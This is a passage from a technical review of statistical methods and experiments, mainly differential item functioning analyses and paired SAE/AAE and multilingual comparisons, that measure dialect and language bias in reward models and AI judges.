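reward = β0 + β1 × quality + β2 × group + β3 × quality × group + error.

This is the straight-line model of measurement invariance written as one equation. β2 is the difference between the groups' intercepts and β3 is the difference between their slopes. The ETS categories do not apply here, because rewards have no fixed unit. If β3 is near zero, we can instead divide β2 by β1 to express the penalty in points of quality. If the reward rises by 0.5 for each point of quality and falls by 0.4 for AAE, an AAE response must be 0.8 points better than an SAE response to get the same reward.

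Prompt offsets can distort β2. Replacing β0 with a separate intercept for each prompt fixes this, because the regression then compares only responses to the same prompt. Estimating β2 this way requires some prompts with responses in both dialects. Otherwise, the regression can't separate β2 from the offsets. It can still estimate β3, because an offset doesn't change how steeply scores rise with quality within a prompt.

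A similar cancellation helps when the wording of the prompt changes and the response stays the same. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a training method that scores each response under two prompts with different demographic wording. The prompts' offsets shift the gap between each response's two scores by the same amount, so subtracting the average gap removes them. The remaining differences show which responses gain or lose more than others from the change of wording, but the subtraction also removes any penalty that applies equally to all responses.

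For an AI judge that chooses between two responses, the researcher can subtract the linear equation for response 2 from the one for response 1 and treat the result as log-odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β1 × (q1 − q2) + β2 × (g1 − g2) + β3 × (q1 × g1 − q2 × g2).

Here P is the probability that response 1 wins, q is quality and g is group. The subtraction cancels β0 and any prompt offset. Adding a constant can account for a judge's bias toward whichever response comes first.

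Suppose β1 is 1.39, β2 is −0.59 and β3 is zero. An AAE response then beats an equally good SAE response 36 per cent of the time, and needs to be 0.42 quality levels better to have an even chance of winning. Estimating β2 requires pairs that mix dialects, because g1 − g2 is zero when both responses are in the same dialect. Same-dialect pairs can still be used to estimate β3, because they show whether the judge separates good responses from bad ones less reliably in AAE.

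The pairwise version also works for reward models, but it uses only which response scored higher. A reward model always makes the same choice for the same pair, so P here is the share of similar pairs in which response 1 wins.

### Item response theory

If a judge marks each response on several points, such as ten yes-or-no items in a rubric, the marks themselves can supply the measure of quality. Item response theory estimates the quality of the responses and the properties of the items together. In its two-parameter model,

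ln(P / (1 − P)) = a × (θ − b),

where θ is the quality of the response and P is the probability that it passes the item. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a is how sharply the item separates good responses from bad ones. A difference in b between dialects, with a the same, is uniform DIF, and a difference in a is non-uniform DIF.

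There are two common tests. A likelihood ratio test compares a model in which the item's parameters can differ between groups with one in which they must be equal. Wang, Strobl and colleagues (2016) call it the most popular choice in *Score-Based Tests of Differential Item Functioning in the Two-Parameter Model*. Lord's test divides the difference between the two groups' estimates of b by the standard error of that difference.

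Both tests need a common scale for the two groups. The quality scale has no natural zero, so a separate analysis of each dialect usually sets that dialect's average quality to zero. If the AAE responses were half a standard deviation better on average, every item would look half a standard deviation easier in AAE, even if the judge treated the dialects identically.

### Anchors and robust scaling

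Testers usually fix the scale with a set of anchor items, which should be free of DIF. But finding such items requires a DIF test, and the test requires anchors. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2024) discusses this circularity and the traditional way around it, called purification. The researcher starts with all the items as anchors, tests each one, removes those that show DIF, and tests again with the remaining anchors. The same procedure can remove items with DIF from the total score used in a Mantel-Haenszel test. Purification can fail when about a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction.

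Halpin proposes a method that needs no anchors chosen in advance. The researcher first analyses each group separately and writes the model as a × θ + d, where a higher d means an easier item. For each item, the researcher then computes

Y = (d_focal − d_reference) / a_focal.

If an item has no DIF, Y estimates the real difference in average quality between the groups, in standard deviations of the focal group. Items without DIF should therefore give about the same Y, and an item with DIF should give a different one.

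Suppose the estimates for six rubric items are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and −0.30. Their average is 0.37, which would make the first five items look slightly too easy for AAE responses. Robust scaling gives an item less weight the further it is from the centre, and no weight if it is further away than sampling error would plausibly put it. If the estimates are precise, the centre is then 0.50, and the sixth item is clearly too hard for AAE responses.

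The method works only if fewer than half of the items have DIF. This could be a serious limit for AI judges, because a judge that scores AAE as careless writing might mark it down on most rubric items. The bias would then show up in the analysis as lower quality.

Wang and colleagues address a different problem: groups don't always have a clear boundary. A text may contain one feature of AAE or twenty. Their tests fit one model to all the data, order the cases by some variable, and add up how strongly each case pulls the estimates up or down. Without DIF, the running total stays near zero. With DIF, it moves away from zero, and the point where it turns suggests where in the order the treatment changes. They applied the tests to a mathematics exam, with students ordered by socioeconomic status. To test a judge's rubric, one could order the responses by the number of AAE features in each.

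### Correcting for many tests

A researcher who tests 100 fair items at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about five false alarms. The same problem arises when a researcher tests one reward model on many dialects and topics.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is one way to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × rank / number of tests. The researcher then flags the item with that p-value and all those ranked before it. With 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value and 0.005 for the tenth smallest.

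Stewart and colleagues used a stricter rule. They simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and set their cutoff at the level that only 5 per cent of those maximums exceeded. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in an analysis at about 5 per cent, but it also misses more real differences.

### A DIF analysis of translated benchmarks

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, November 2026) is one of the larger DIF analyses of AI data. It tested whether benchmark questions stay equally difficult when translated, with language models as the examinees. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, 102 models answered every problem in 11 languages. On Global MMLU, 103 models answered 400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. All were open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

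The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question separately in each language, using a model without the discrimination parameter. They chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank changed least across languages (63 of the 250 on MGSM). They used the anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested the remaining questions for a change in difficulty, with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5 per cent.

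| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions showing DIF, average across languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Lowest and highest language | 34% and 63% | 21% and 69% |
| Mean shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

A logit is a unit of log-odds. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, making the question 1.14 logits harder lowers that chance to 24 per cent.

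Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. About half of all the Swahili questions on Global MMLU are flagged even if all the anchors are sound, a share that is roughly the limit for Halpin's method.

The anchor correction accounts for models being generally weaker in one language than in another, so if translation made every question harder by the same amount, the analysis would treat this as lower ability. Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty, because discrimination varied too much between languages to provide anchors, so the study can't detect non-uniform DIF.

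The results by subject are harder to interpret. On Global MMLU, the rate of DIF was highest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (45.1 per cent) and lowest in the humanities (23.5 per cent). Yet the order of questions by difficulty was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects. These findings are compatible because questions can keep their order while the gaps in difficulty between them change. A DIF test is also more likely to flag a shift in a question's difficulty when it can estimate that difficulty precisely.

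The study gives a reason to be cautious about translated test sets for reward models, although it did not test reward models itself. Translation may change individual items in ways that don't show up in an overall average.

### Tools and proposals for AI scoring

The most developed tool is aiDIF, a free package for the statistical language R. In its October 2026 manual, Hait (2026), in *Package {aiDIF}*, combines robust scaling with a comparison of human and AI scores. For each item, it computes

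differential AI scoring bias = DIF under AI scoring − DIF under human scoring.

If an item is 0.5 logits too hard for AAE writers when people mark it and 0.9 when an AI marks it, the AI has added 0.4 logits of bias. If both figures were 0.5, the added bias would be zero, although the item would still be unfair. A zero therefore means that the AI is no more biased than the human markers, who may be biased themselves.

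As in other DIF tests, the scales need aligning. The package can do this by estimating a shift common to all items and removing it, which assumes that most items have no added bias. In a simulation where the AI's scores separated good and bad answers less sharply and the groups differed in average ability, the test without this step gave false positives about 16 per cent of the time instead of 5. Removing the shift fixed this, but it would also make an AI that penalised AAE equally on every item appear unbiased. The manual uses simulated AI scores and reports no results for real ones. The package also needs several item scores per response, so it is better suited to judges that grade against a rubric than to ordinary reward models.

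*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges with Matched-Pair Red-Team* (Assuncao, 2026) proposes a DIF test for AI judges that mark students' work. The judge never receives the student's group. Afterwards, the system matches responses on human ratings, compares the groups, and assigns the A, B and C categories to differences against the focal group. It also checks pairs of equally good answers in different varieties of English, and does not allow the judge to be certified as fair on synthetic data alone. The July 2026 proposal includes no results.

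*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends DIF analysis for the human labels behind reward models. If two groups of labelers understand "helpful" differently, their disagreement may reflect the wording of the instructions more than their preferences. Many-facet Rasch models are a related approach that has been applied to real ratings. *Rating the Raters* uses them to place AI judges on a scale set by human raters.

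As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full DIF analysis of a trained reward model, meaning an analysis that matches responses on an outside measure of quality and tests for both uniform and non-uniform DIF. This may be partly because suitable data is lacking. Public datasets such as HelpSteer2 have human ratings of quality, but the analysis would also need many responses in African American English (AAE) at each quality level, and these datasets contain little AAE.

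The closest studies use simpler comparisons. Song and colleagues compare reward models' average scores for different groups without matching the responses on quality, so the gaps they find can mix DIF with impact. Mire and colleagues examine how 17 reward models choose between pairs of responses in SAE and in AAE. They rely on the conversion between dialects, rather than a matching variable, to keep quality the same.

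## Experiments with the same text in two dialects

A paired experiment gives a reward model or AI judge two versions of a text that differ only in dialect. The researcher subtracts the score of the African American English (AAE) version from the score of the Standard American English (SAE) version in each pair, then averages the differences. If the two versions are equally good, a consistent difference is differential item functioning (DIF). Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because both versions have the same topic and facts.

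The researcher can convert the response, the prompt or both. Converting only the response tests whether the scorer gives lower scores to answers in AAE. Converting the prompt also introduces prompt offsets.

### How researchers make the pairs

Mire and colleagues converted RewardBench items from SAE to AAE with two programs. VALUE applies ten rules, most of them grammatical, such as leaving out "is". PhonATe then respells words to reflect AAE pronunciation, so "upload" can become "uploat".

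Speakers of AAE had already checked both programs. For VALUE, three speakers judged more than 2,500 sentence pairs, and the majority accepted each rule's changes at least 91.4 per cent of the time. But the more changes a response contains, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If a response contains ten changes, each with an independent 91.4 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 41 per cent. For PhonATe, linguistics students who speak AAE rated converted social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

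A dialect detector found little AAE in the converted responses. It gave the chosen responses an average AAE probability of 0.06 before conversion and 0.10 after, compared with 0.39 for AAE written by people. The detector was trained on tweets and may work poorly on formal prose. Even so, the converted responses probably read more like SAE with a few AAE features than like something an AAE speaker would write.

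Human rewriters often work in the other direction, from AAE to SAE. Mire and colleagues also used 2,019 AAE tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten this way, and 346 similar pairs from online sources and transcribed speech. The AAE in these pairs is authentic, but the rewriter may also tidy up the writing in other ways or misread the original. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, by Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, contains a clear mistake. A student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", where the extra negatives only reinforce the first. The standardised version is "any one can pay more than 12$ dollars", which means the opposite.

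*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used an embedding model to check whether the two texts in each pair had the same meaning. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where identical lists score 1, unrelated texts averaged 0.41, the tweet pairs scored 0.92, and rule-made pairs scored above 0.98. These results rule out large changes in meaning but not small ones. Replacing 5 per cent of the characters in the tweets at random still left a similarity of 0.956, although most readers would mark down a text with that many typing errors.

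### Seventeen reward models

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve were ordinary reward models, and the other five were language models built with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. A DPO model's score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after DPO training to its probability before.

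The researchers first measured pairwise accuracy on the 1,843 items, with the prompt and both responses in the same dialect. All 17 models chose the better response less often in AAE. Average accuracy fell from about 78 to 74 per cent, and the drops for individual models ranged from 1 to 7 points.

To test each drop, the researchers looked at the items that a model got right in only one dialect. If dialect made no difference, changes from right to wrong would be about as common as changes from wrong to right. The imbalance was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models after a correction for multiple tests.

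Some of the changes would matter to users. In SAE, one DPO model, Matter-0.1-7B, scored a refusal to give a partner's iPhone PIN higher than an answer that gave one, but in AAE it scored the answer with the PIN higher. For a request for help with blood test results, InternLM2-20B, the most accurate model in SAE, scored a cautious reply higher than an eager offer to review them in SAE, but scored the offer higher in AAE. The blood test prompt was identical in both dialects, so changing only the responses reversed the choice. The researchers selected these examples, which therefore don't show how common such failures are.

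A fixed penalty on AAE would cancel out here, so the models must have been worse at telling good responses from bad ones, as they would be with non-uniform DIF. But conversion errors could have the same effect, for example by garbling the detail that made one response better. The test also assumes that the better response in SAE is still better in AAE, which the researchers checked only informally.

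A useful control would be to add similar amounts of noise unrelated to dialect. Yang did this with language models solving reasoning problems, though not with reward models. Putting the problems in AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while random character changes and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Most reward models are built from language models, so this is some reason to think the drop Mire and colleagues found is more than a reaction to messy text.

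### Lower scores for AAE, but not for tweets

Mire and colleagues then directly compared the scores of the SAE and AAE versions. They reported the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation. A positive d means the SAE versions scored higher on average.

On the converted RewardBench texts, every model favoured Standard American English (SAE), with effects from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. If these are standard deviations of the differences within pairs, as is usual in a paired test, and the differences are normally distributed, the SAE version scored higher in about 67 per cent of pairs for the least affected model and 85 per cent for the most affected.

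On the 2,365 human-written pairs, the effects ranged from −0.65 to 0.34. Six models significantly favoured SAE, nine significantly favoured AAE, and two showed no clear preference. The researchers also correlated each text's score with its AAE probability from the dialect detector. On the human-written texts, the correlation was negative for nine of the 17 models, so texts with more AAE features tended to score lower. This is weaker evidence than the paired comparison because the texts cover different subjects and may differ in quality.

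Finally, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and compared an SAE response with its AAE version. Every reward model favoured the SAE response, with effects from 0.39 to 0.96 after SAE prompts and from 0.34 to 0.85 after AAE prompts. Switching the prompt to AAE lowered the average effect only from 0.62 to 0.57. A language model trained with one of these reward models would therefore be rewarded for answering AAE speakers in SAE, which is a fault only if quality includes answering in the user's dialect.

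Ordinary language models have a similar tendency. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models, and all six gave SAE continuations a higher probability than AAE ones, even after a passage in AAE. When the models had to choose between two continuations of an AAE passage, most still preferred SAE. Microsoft's Phi-4 chose SAE 59.9 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemma-3 chose AAE 63.4 per cent of the time. Reward models may therefore get part of their preference for SAE from the language models they are built from, before any training on preference data.

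### Why the two kinds of pairs disagree

Conversion errors are the simplest explanation for the disagreement. They can lower AAE scores only in the RewardBench pairs, because the tweets were originally written in AAE. Speakers accepted most of the changes that the rules make, but their checks don't show how much a few errors affect the score of a long response.

A related explanation is that rule-made AAE is unnatural. Yang's data allow a partial check using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. AAE made by Multi-VALUE, a later program that covers 50 dialects of English, had 3.13 times the perplexity of the SAE original. For the 2,019 human-written tweets, the ratio was 2.89. These ratios are close, so unexpectedness alone probably doesn't explain why reward models penalised rule-made AAE but not human-written AAE. The comparison is indirect, though, because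 the rule-made texts were not the RewardBench conversions.

The direction of conversion could also matter. The original text is in SAE in the RewardBench pairs and in AAE in the tweet pairs. If reward models tend to prefer originals to converted copies, they will favour SAE in the RewardBench pairs and AAE in the tweet pairs, which is roughly the pattern in the data. Researchers could test this by converting AAE texts to SAE and back, then comparing the results with the originals.

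Mire and colleagues emphasise that the tweets have no prompts, so they scored them as responses to an empty prompt, and the effect of this on reward models is unknown. Both versions of a tweet have the same empty prompt, so any fixed amount the prompt adds to the scores cancels when they are compared. But the models were trained to score answers to requests, and it is unclear what makes one tweet a better answer than another when there was no request. The models may also score AAE differently in a tweet, where it is common, than in an assistant's answer, where their training data contained almost none. The researchers ran the dialect detector on public preference datasets used to train these models and found consistently low AAE scores.

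The results also depend on the type of model. The three strongest preferences for AAE on the tweets (−0.44, −0.49 and −0.65) all came from DPO models. Among the 12 ordinary reward models, the effects ranged only from −0.26 to 0.33, so their results still differ between datasets, but by less.

There is therefore strong evidence that these 17 models give lower scores to assistant answers after this particular conversion, but much weaker evidence that they do the same to AAE as people write it. To settle the question, AAE speakers would need to write answers to ordinary prompts, and other speakers would need to check that the SAE versions are equal in quality.

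### *The Dialect Tax* and the prompt offset

In August 2026, Yang tested ten newer reward models from three developers, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The texts were 1,200 reasoning problems in SAE and AAE, covering algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning. Each problem came with its correct answer, which was the same in both versions:

gap = r(SAE problem, answer) − r(AAE problem, answer).

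Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant gap. Five of these scored the answer higher after the SAE problem, and three scored it higher after the AAE problem. Two reward models from the research institute Ai2 had gaps in opposite directions, although both were built on versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the base version had a gap of 0.41, and the one built on the version trained to follow instructions had a gap of −0.19.

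The direction of the gap also changed with the task. Averaged over the models, the gap favoured SAE in algorithms (0.43) and mathematics (0.04), and AAE in logic (−0.08) and planning (−0.14). The mathematics result was not statistically significant. All four effects were small, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.25 in either direction. The models' scores have very different spreads, so the models with the widest spreads affect the averages most.

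This experiment changes the prompt and keeps the response, so the gap may be only a prompt offset, which would help explain why it varies so much between models and tasks. Yang warns that biases in a reward model spread to the language models that developers train with it. A pure offset need not spread this way, because it doesn't change the best possible trained model. Comparing the margins between right and wrong answers would remove the offset, but each problem would also need a wrong answer.

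Yang also scored single tokens as responses to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever "in one word or subword". Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The average effect was 0.27 across five dialects and 0.24 for AAE alone.

The prompt was the same for all tokens, so an offset can't explain this result. But the tokens have different meanings, so "lil" and "regardless" may not be equally good answers to the question. The result is evidence against the idea that reward models give low scores to every word associated with AAE, but it doesn't show that they give higher scores to real answers written in AAE.

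The same criterion applies to each test by Mire and colleagues. Their scores for the converted pairs differ from both sets of results in the fixed-prompt test, which suggests that they converted both the prompt and the response.

| Test | What differs between the scores compared | Could a prompt offset contribute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, accuracy | better and worse response, same prompt and dialect | no | about 4 points lower in AAE |
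| Mire and colleagues, converted pairs | response and probably prompt | yes | SAE higher, 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written pairs | text only, with an empty prompt | no | mixed, −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Mire and colleagues, fixed prompt | response only | no | SAE higher, 0.34 to 0.96 |
| Yang, whole problems | prompt only | yes, it could be the whole gap | mixed, at most 0.25 either way |
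| Yang, single tokens | response, including its meaning | no | dialect tokens higher, 0.27 on average |

The fixed-prompt test is the best evidence of a penalty on AAE responses, since an offset can't explain the result, but the test still depends on the quality of the conversion. Yang's results don't contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because Yang never compared the same answer in two dialects.

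### AI judges that see both versions

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) compared how models rate two texts shown separately and shown side by side, using the same 2,019 tweet pairs. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model from OpenAI rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness, laziness and incoherence. Even when they saw both tweets together, the models gave each tweet its own ratings. For tweets shown separately, the researchers repeated the ratings five times and kept the most common answer.

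When the three models rated each tweet on its own, they gave SAE tweets higher ratings for positive traits and AAE tweets higher ratings for negative ones. The gaps were mostly small or moderate. Articulation had one of the largest, with a Cohen's d of about 0.59 to 0.69 across the models, and determination had the smallest.

Most of the gaps grew when the tweets appeared together. DeepSeek-V3 changed most. Its effect size increased by about 52 per cent on average, and the share of traits on which its effect was above 0.5 rose from 67 to 91 per cent. Some other Llama models showed gaps in the same direction, but presenting the tweets together did not consistently widen them.

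Seeing the tweets together may draw attention to the dialect, since two tweets with the same intent differ in little else. Real answers also differ in content, so the increase could be smaller when a judge compares them. The traits also don't measure answer quality, and a judge might call a tweet unsophisticated but still score an accurate answer in the same dialect fairly. The study therefore gives a reason to test pairwise and pointwise judging separately, but it doesn't show how much either method penalizes AAE answers.

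The researchers also named the dialects in the prompt. When the tweets appeared side by side, this widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. When each tweet appeared alone, the labels made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B somewhat less biased by the same measure.

Another of their measures is the average absolute difference between the two ratings in each pair. For Llama-3.1-8B in isolation, it was 0.27 for incoherence on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure can detect opposite biases that would cancel in an ordinary average, but random variation also increases it. Even a judge with no dialect bias would score above zero if it sometimes gave different ratings to the same tweet.

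### What fairness fine-tuning repaired

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in Llama-3.1-8B through fine-tuning (further training on examples). For each pair, they trained the model to give both versions the ratings it had given the SAE tweet in isolation. They chose the SAE ratings because these were less negative, and they don't treat SAE as the correct way to write.

In isolation, the fine-tuning reduced the gap on about half of the 12 traits. In the detailed results, the gaps for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence shrank, while those for intelligence, articulation, aggression and rudeness grew. The paper's summaries list different sets of improved traits, so the results for individual traits should be read with caution.

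The improvement did not carry over reliably to side-by-side ratings, where the gaps shrank for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression but grew for the other eight traits. Training a judge to give equal ratings in one format may therefore leave it biased in another. The method also used the model's own ratings as training targets, so it could at best make ratings equal across the two dialects, without making them more accurate.

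Asking the model in the prompt to be fair worked better in some cases. It reduced bias on several traits in isolation and in the side-by-side condition. But the results varied with the prompt's wording and from run to run, and the researchers considered fine-tuning more predictable.

### Toxicity judgments across 60 varieties

Toxicity judges rate how harmful a text is, and developers can use them to filter training data. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three such judges on 60 language varieties in ten groups. The researchers started with English statements that people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. They used a program called Multi-VALUE to convert the statements into ten other varieties of English, including AAE. They machine-translated the statements into most of the other languages and used a second program to convert the Finnish translations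 into regional dialects.

People rated the original statements in SAE, so prejudice against AAE couldn't affect the ratings, as it can when people rate real AAE posts. However, the ratings are valid for the converted versions only if conversion doesn't change the toxicity.

The researchers grouped the ratings into three levels and counted how often each judge agreed with the human raters. Agreement fell from 61.2 per cent in SAE to 57.1 per cent in AAE for Aya-23, and from 63.5 to 59.4 per cent for a version of Mistral NeMo. Both judges also agreed with the raters less often on each of the other nine converted varieties of English than on SAE.

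Faisal and colleagues summarised such gaps as a dialectal consistency score, which starts at 100 per cent and falls by the average difference between a judge's agreement with people in the standard variety and in its dialects. The three judges averaged 96 per cent for consistency and 49 per cent for agreement with people. A judge that is equally inaccurate in the standard variety and every dialect gets a perfect consistency score. In Finnish, Aya-23 scored 99.0 per cent for consistency, although it agreed with people only about 45 per cent of the time. Mistral NeMo scored 87.5 per cent because its agreement was 53.7 per cent in standard Finnish and 37 to 44 per cent in the dialects.

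The consistency score also does not show the direction of errors. Lower agreement could mean that a judge rates harmless AAE statements as toxic, misses toxic ones, or both. A DIF analysis would compare the average toxicity ratings of the two versions at each level of human-rated toxicity. The published version of the study (Faisal et al., 2025) covers five models and also finds that agreement with people is the most persistent problem.

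*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) counted how often four language models changed their verdicts in a related task, hate speech classification, when a text signaled one of five linguistic identities. Adding dialect features changed the verdicts more often than adding a phrase that stated the speaker's identity, and larger models changed their verdicts less often. So even if a text doesn't state the speaker's identity, its dialect can still affect a classifier's verdict.

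### Grading student work

Tests of automated grading address quality more directly, since the grader must judge whether an answer is good. Siedahmed and colleagues collected 394 answers to mathematics questions from an online learning platform used in American middle and high schools. The answers came from schools with many Black students, and each contained one of four grammatical features found in AAE, such as multiple negatives or habitual "be". A researcher wrote a second version of each answer, standardising only that feature. GPT-4o then scored both versions from 0 to 4.

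The original answers averaged 1.36 and the edited ones 1.39. The study reports a difference of 0.02 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 against the originals to 0.09 in their favour. This is no clear evidence of a penalty, and it makes a penalty of 0.2 points unlikely. The researchers say a penalty of that size could lower a student's grade by half a letter over a whole assignment.

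The edits were small, though, and most edited answers still contained spelling mistakes or other nonstandard grammar, so the experiment measured the effect of one feature, not AAE as a whole. The interval is about as wide as it would be if the analysis had ignored the pairing, so a fully paired analysis of the same scores might be more precise.

A second prompt identified the dialect as AAE, listed the four features and instructed GPT-4o not to mark them down. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the edited ones. The researchers suggest that the edited answers may have gained too because they still contained other AAE features, or typing errors that GPT-4o mistook for dialect. But the second prompt also had an easier rubric, which could account for much of the increase. It required only complete and correct work for full marks, while the first required a complete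 explanation. The extra 0.08 points for the original answers is a better estimate of how the dialect instructions affected the scoring of the four features, though the researchers didn't test whether that difference is statistically significant.

The researchers also review earlier essay-grading experiments in which GPT-4 was slightly less biased against AAE than human graders were. Essay graders have more reason to reward standard grammar than mathematics graders do, so a null result in mathematics may not apply to essays.

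Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, made larger and more controlled changes to 5,875 essays by students in grades 7 to 10. A program added one of four kinds of variation: spelling errors, Spanish nouns ("Tierra" for "Earth"), Spanish words that resemble English ones ("océano"), or mixed phrases ("en la Earth"). It changed 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the eligible words or phrases. The researchers told GPT-4o to score the essays from 0 to 100, judging only the content and ignoring language errors.

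GPT-4o also scored each unchanged essay twice. This gives a baseline for random variation, which the dialect studies of tweets and mathematics answers lack. The researchers divided the essays into four groups by their first score and compared the effect of each change with the difference between the two scores of the unchanged essays. The baseline also accounts for regression to the mean, because an essay with a very low first score will probably score higher the second time even if nobody changes it.

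All four kinds of variation lowered scores relative to the baseline, and larger changes generally lowered them more. Spelling errors had the greatest effect, but the comparison is uneven because a 20 per cent change means misspelling 20 per cent of all words in an essay, but replacing only 20 per cent of its nouns with Spanish ones.

This design comes close to a DIF analysis, because it compares scores at several levels of quality. The raw losses were larger for essays with higher first scores, as they would be with non-uniform DIF, but regression to the mean produces part of that pattern. Also, the matching variable is GPT-4o's own score, so if GPT-4o misjudges what makes an essay good, the groups will reflect that error.

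The changes also made scores less predictable. Among the weakest quarter of essays, replacing 40 per cent of the eligible words with similar Spanish ones raised one essay's score from 15 to 60 out of 100 and lowered another's from 45 to 0. Such errors partly cancel out in an average, but they still affect individual students' scores.

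## Experiments with the same text in many languages

Researchers can run the same kind of paired experiment with translations, giving a scorer one prompt and response in many languages. These studies cover more groups than most of the dialect experiments, but they usually translate the prompt as well as the response, so prompt offsets can contribute to the score gaps between languages.

### A translated RewardBench

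Much of this work uses the dataset *M-RewardBench*. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built it by translating the RewardBench items into 23 other languages with Google Translate. They then checked the translations by hand and dropped prompts with several errors or ideas specific to English, which left 2,869 items.

Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also chose between the two responses in a sample of items. At first they agreed with the original labels 80–87 per cent of the time. After the filtering and a discussion of some safety items with the researchers, agreement rose to 94–98 per cent. The better response therefore usually stays better in translation, but this check doesn't show that each response is as good in Hindi as in English.

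All 25 scorers had lower pairwise accuracy on the translations than on the English originals. AI judges lost 3 percentage points on average, while ordinary reward models and DPO models each lost more than 8. Translation errors probably explain part of the loss, since accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate than with a weaker translation system.

### Higher scores for languages with less training data

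In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used the same items to compare the scores themselves. They say professional translators produced the translations, which doesn't match Gureja and colleagues' account. They tested English and 22 other languages with four reward models (URM-LLaMA, BTRM-Qwen, Skywork-Gemma and Skywork-LLaMA) and four AI judges (Aya Expanse, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and M-Prometheus). The judges received their instructions in the language of the text.

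Zhou and colleagues scored only the rejected response from each pair, because scores for the better responses bunch together at the top of the scale. They used about 100 items per language in each of RewardBench's four categories. These are some of the averages:

| Language | AI judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
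| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges gave Hindi, the highest-scoring language, half a point more than Italian, the lowest. The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight scorers.

The reward model figures are harder to interpret because their unit seems to be the spread of the averages for each language and category. A gap of 1 therefore doesn't mean one standard deviation of individual scores. The significance tests, which give a better idea of the size of the language effect, imply that language accounts for about 1 to 7 per cent of the variance in individual scores for the reward models, and about 1 per cent for the judges. Most of the variation comes from the responses.

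Languages with less training data tended to get higher scores. Zhou and colleagues used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, to estimate how much training data it had. For the reward models, the Spearman correlation between this share and the average score was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the rankings were exact opposites. The relationship was weaker for the judges.

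The individual reward models fit this pattern too. Skywork-LLaMA gave English its lowest average in all four categories. BTRM-Qwen, built on a Chinese company's language model, gave Chinese its lowest average in three of the four and English its second lowest. Each model therefore gave its lowest scores in a language that its underlying language model probably knows well.

However, "lower-resource" is relative here, since Zhou and colleagues class 17 of the 23 languages as high-resource, including Hindi, and the other six as medium. They included no language with very little data, such as Yoruba. Indonesian is an exception, because the reward models gave it low scores despite its medium classification. Languages written in the Latin alphabet also tended to score lower, so it is hard to separate the effect of script from that of training data.

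The researchers repeated the test on the Safety and Chat Hard categories with two more judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 0.63 points on Safety and 0.55 on Chat Hard for GPT-4.1-mini, and 1.28 on Safety and 0.71 on Chat Hard for Qwen3-32B. English was among the three lowest-scoring languages every time, and the correlations with training data ranged from −0.58 to −0.73.

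### One threshold for every language

Small differences in average score can have large effects when a filter uses the same threshold for every language. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the median score for each model and category, then counted how many responses in each language passed. In the Chat Hard category, the highest and lowest acceptance rates differed by 43 percentage points, averaged over the four reward models.

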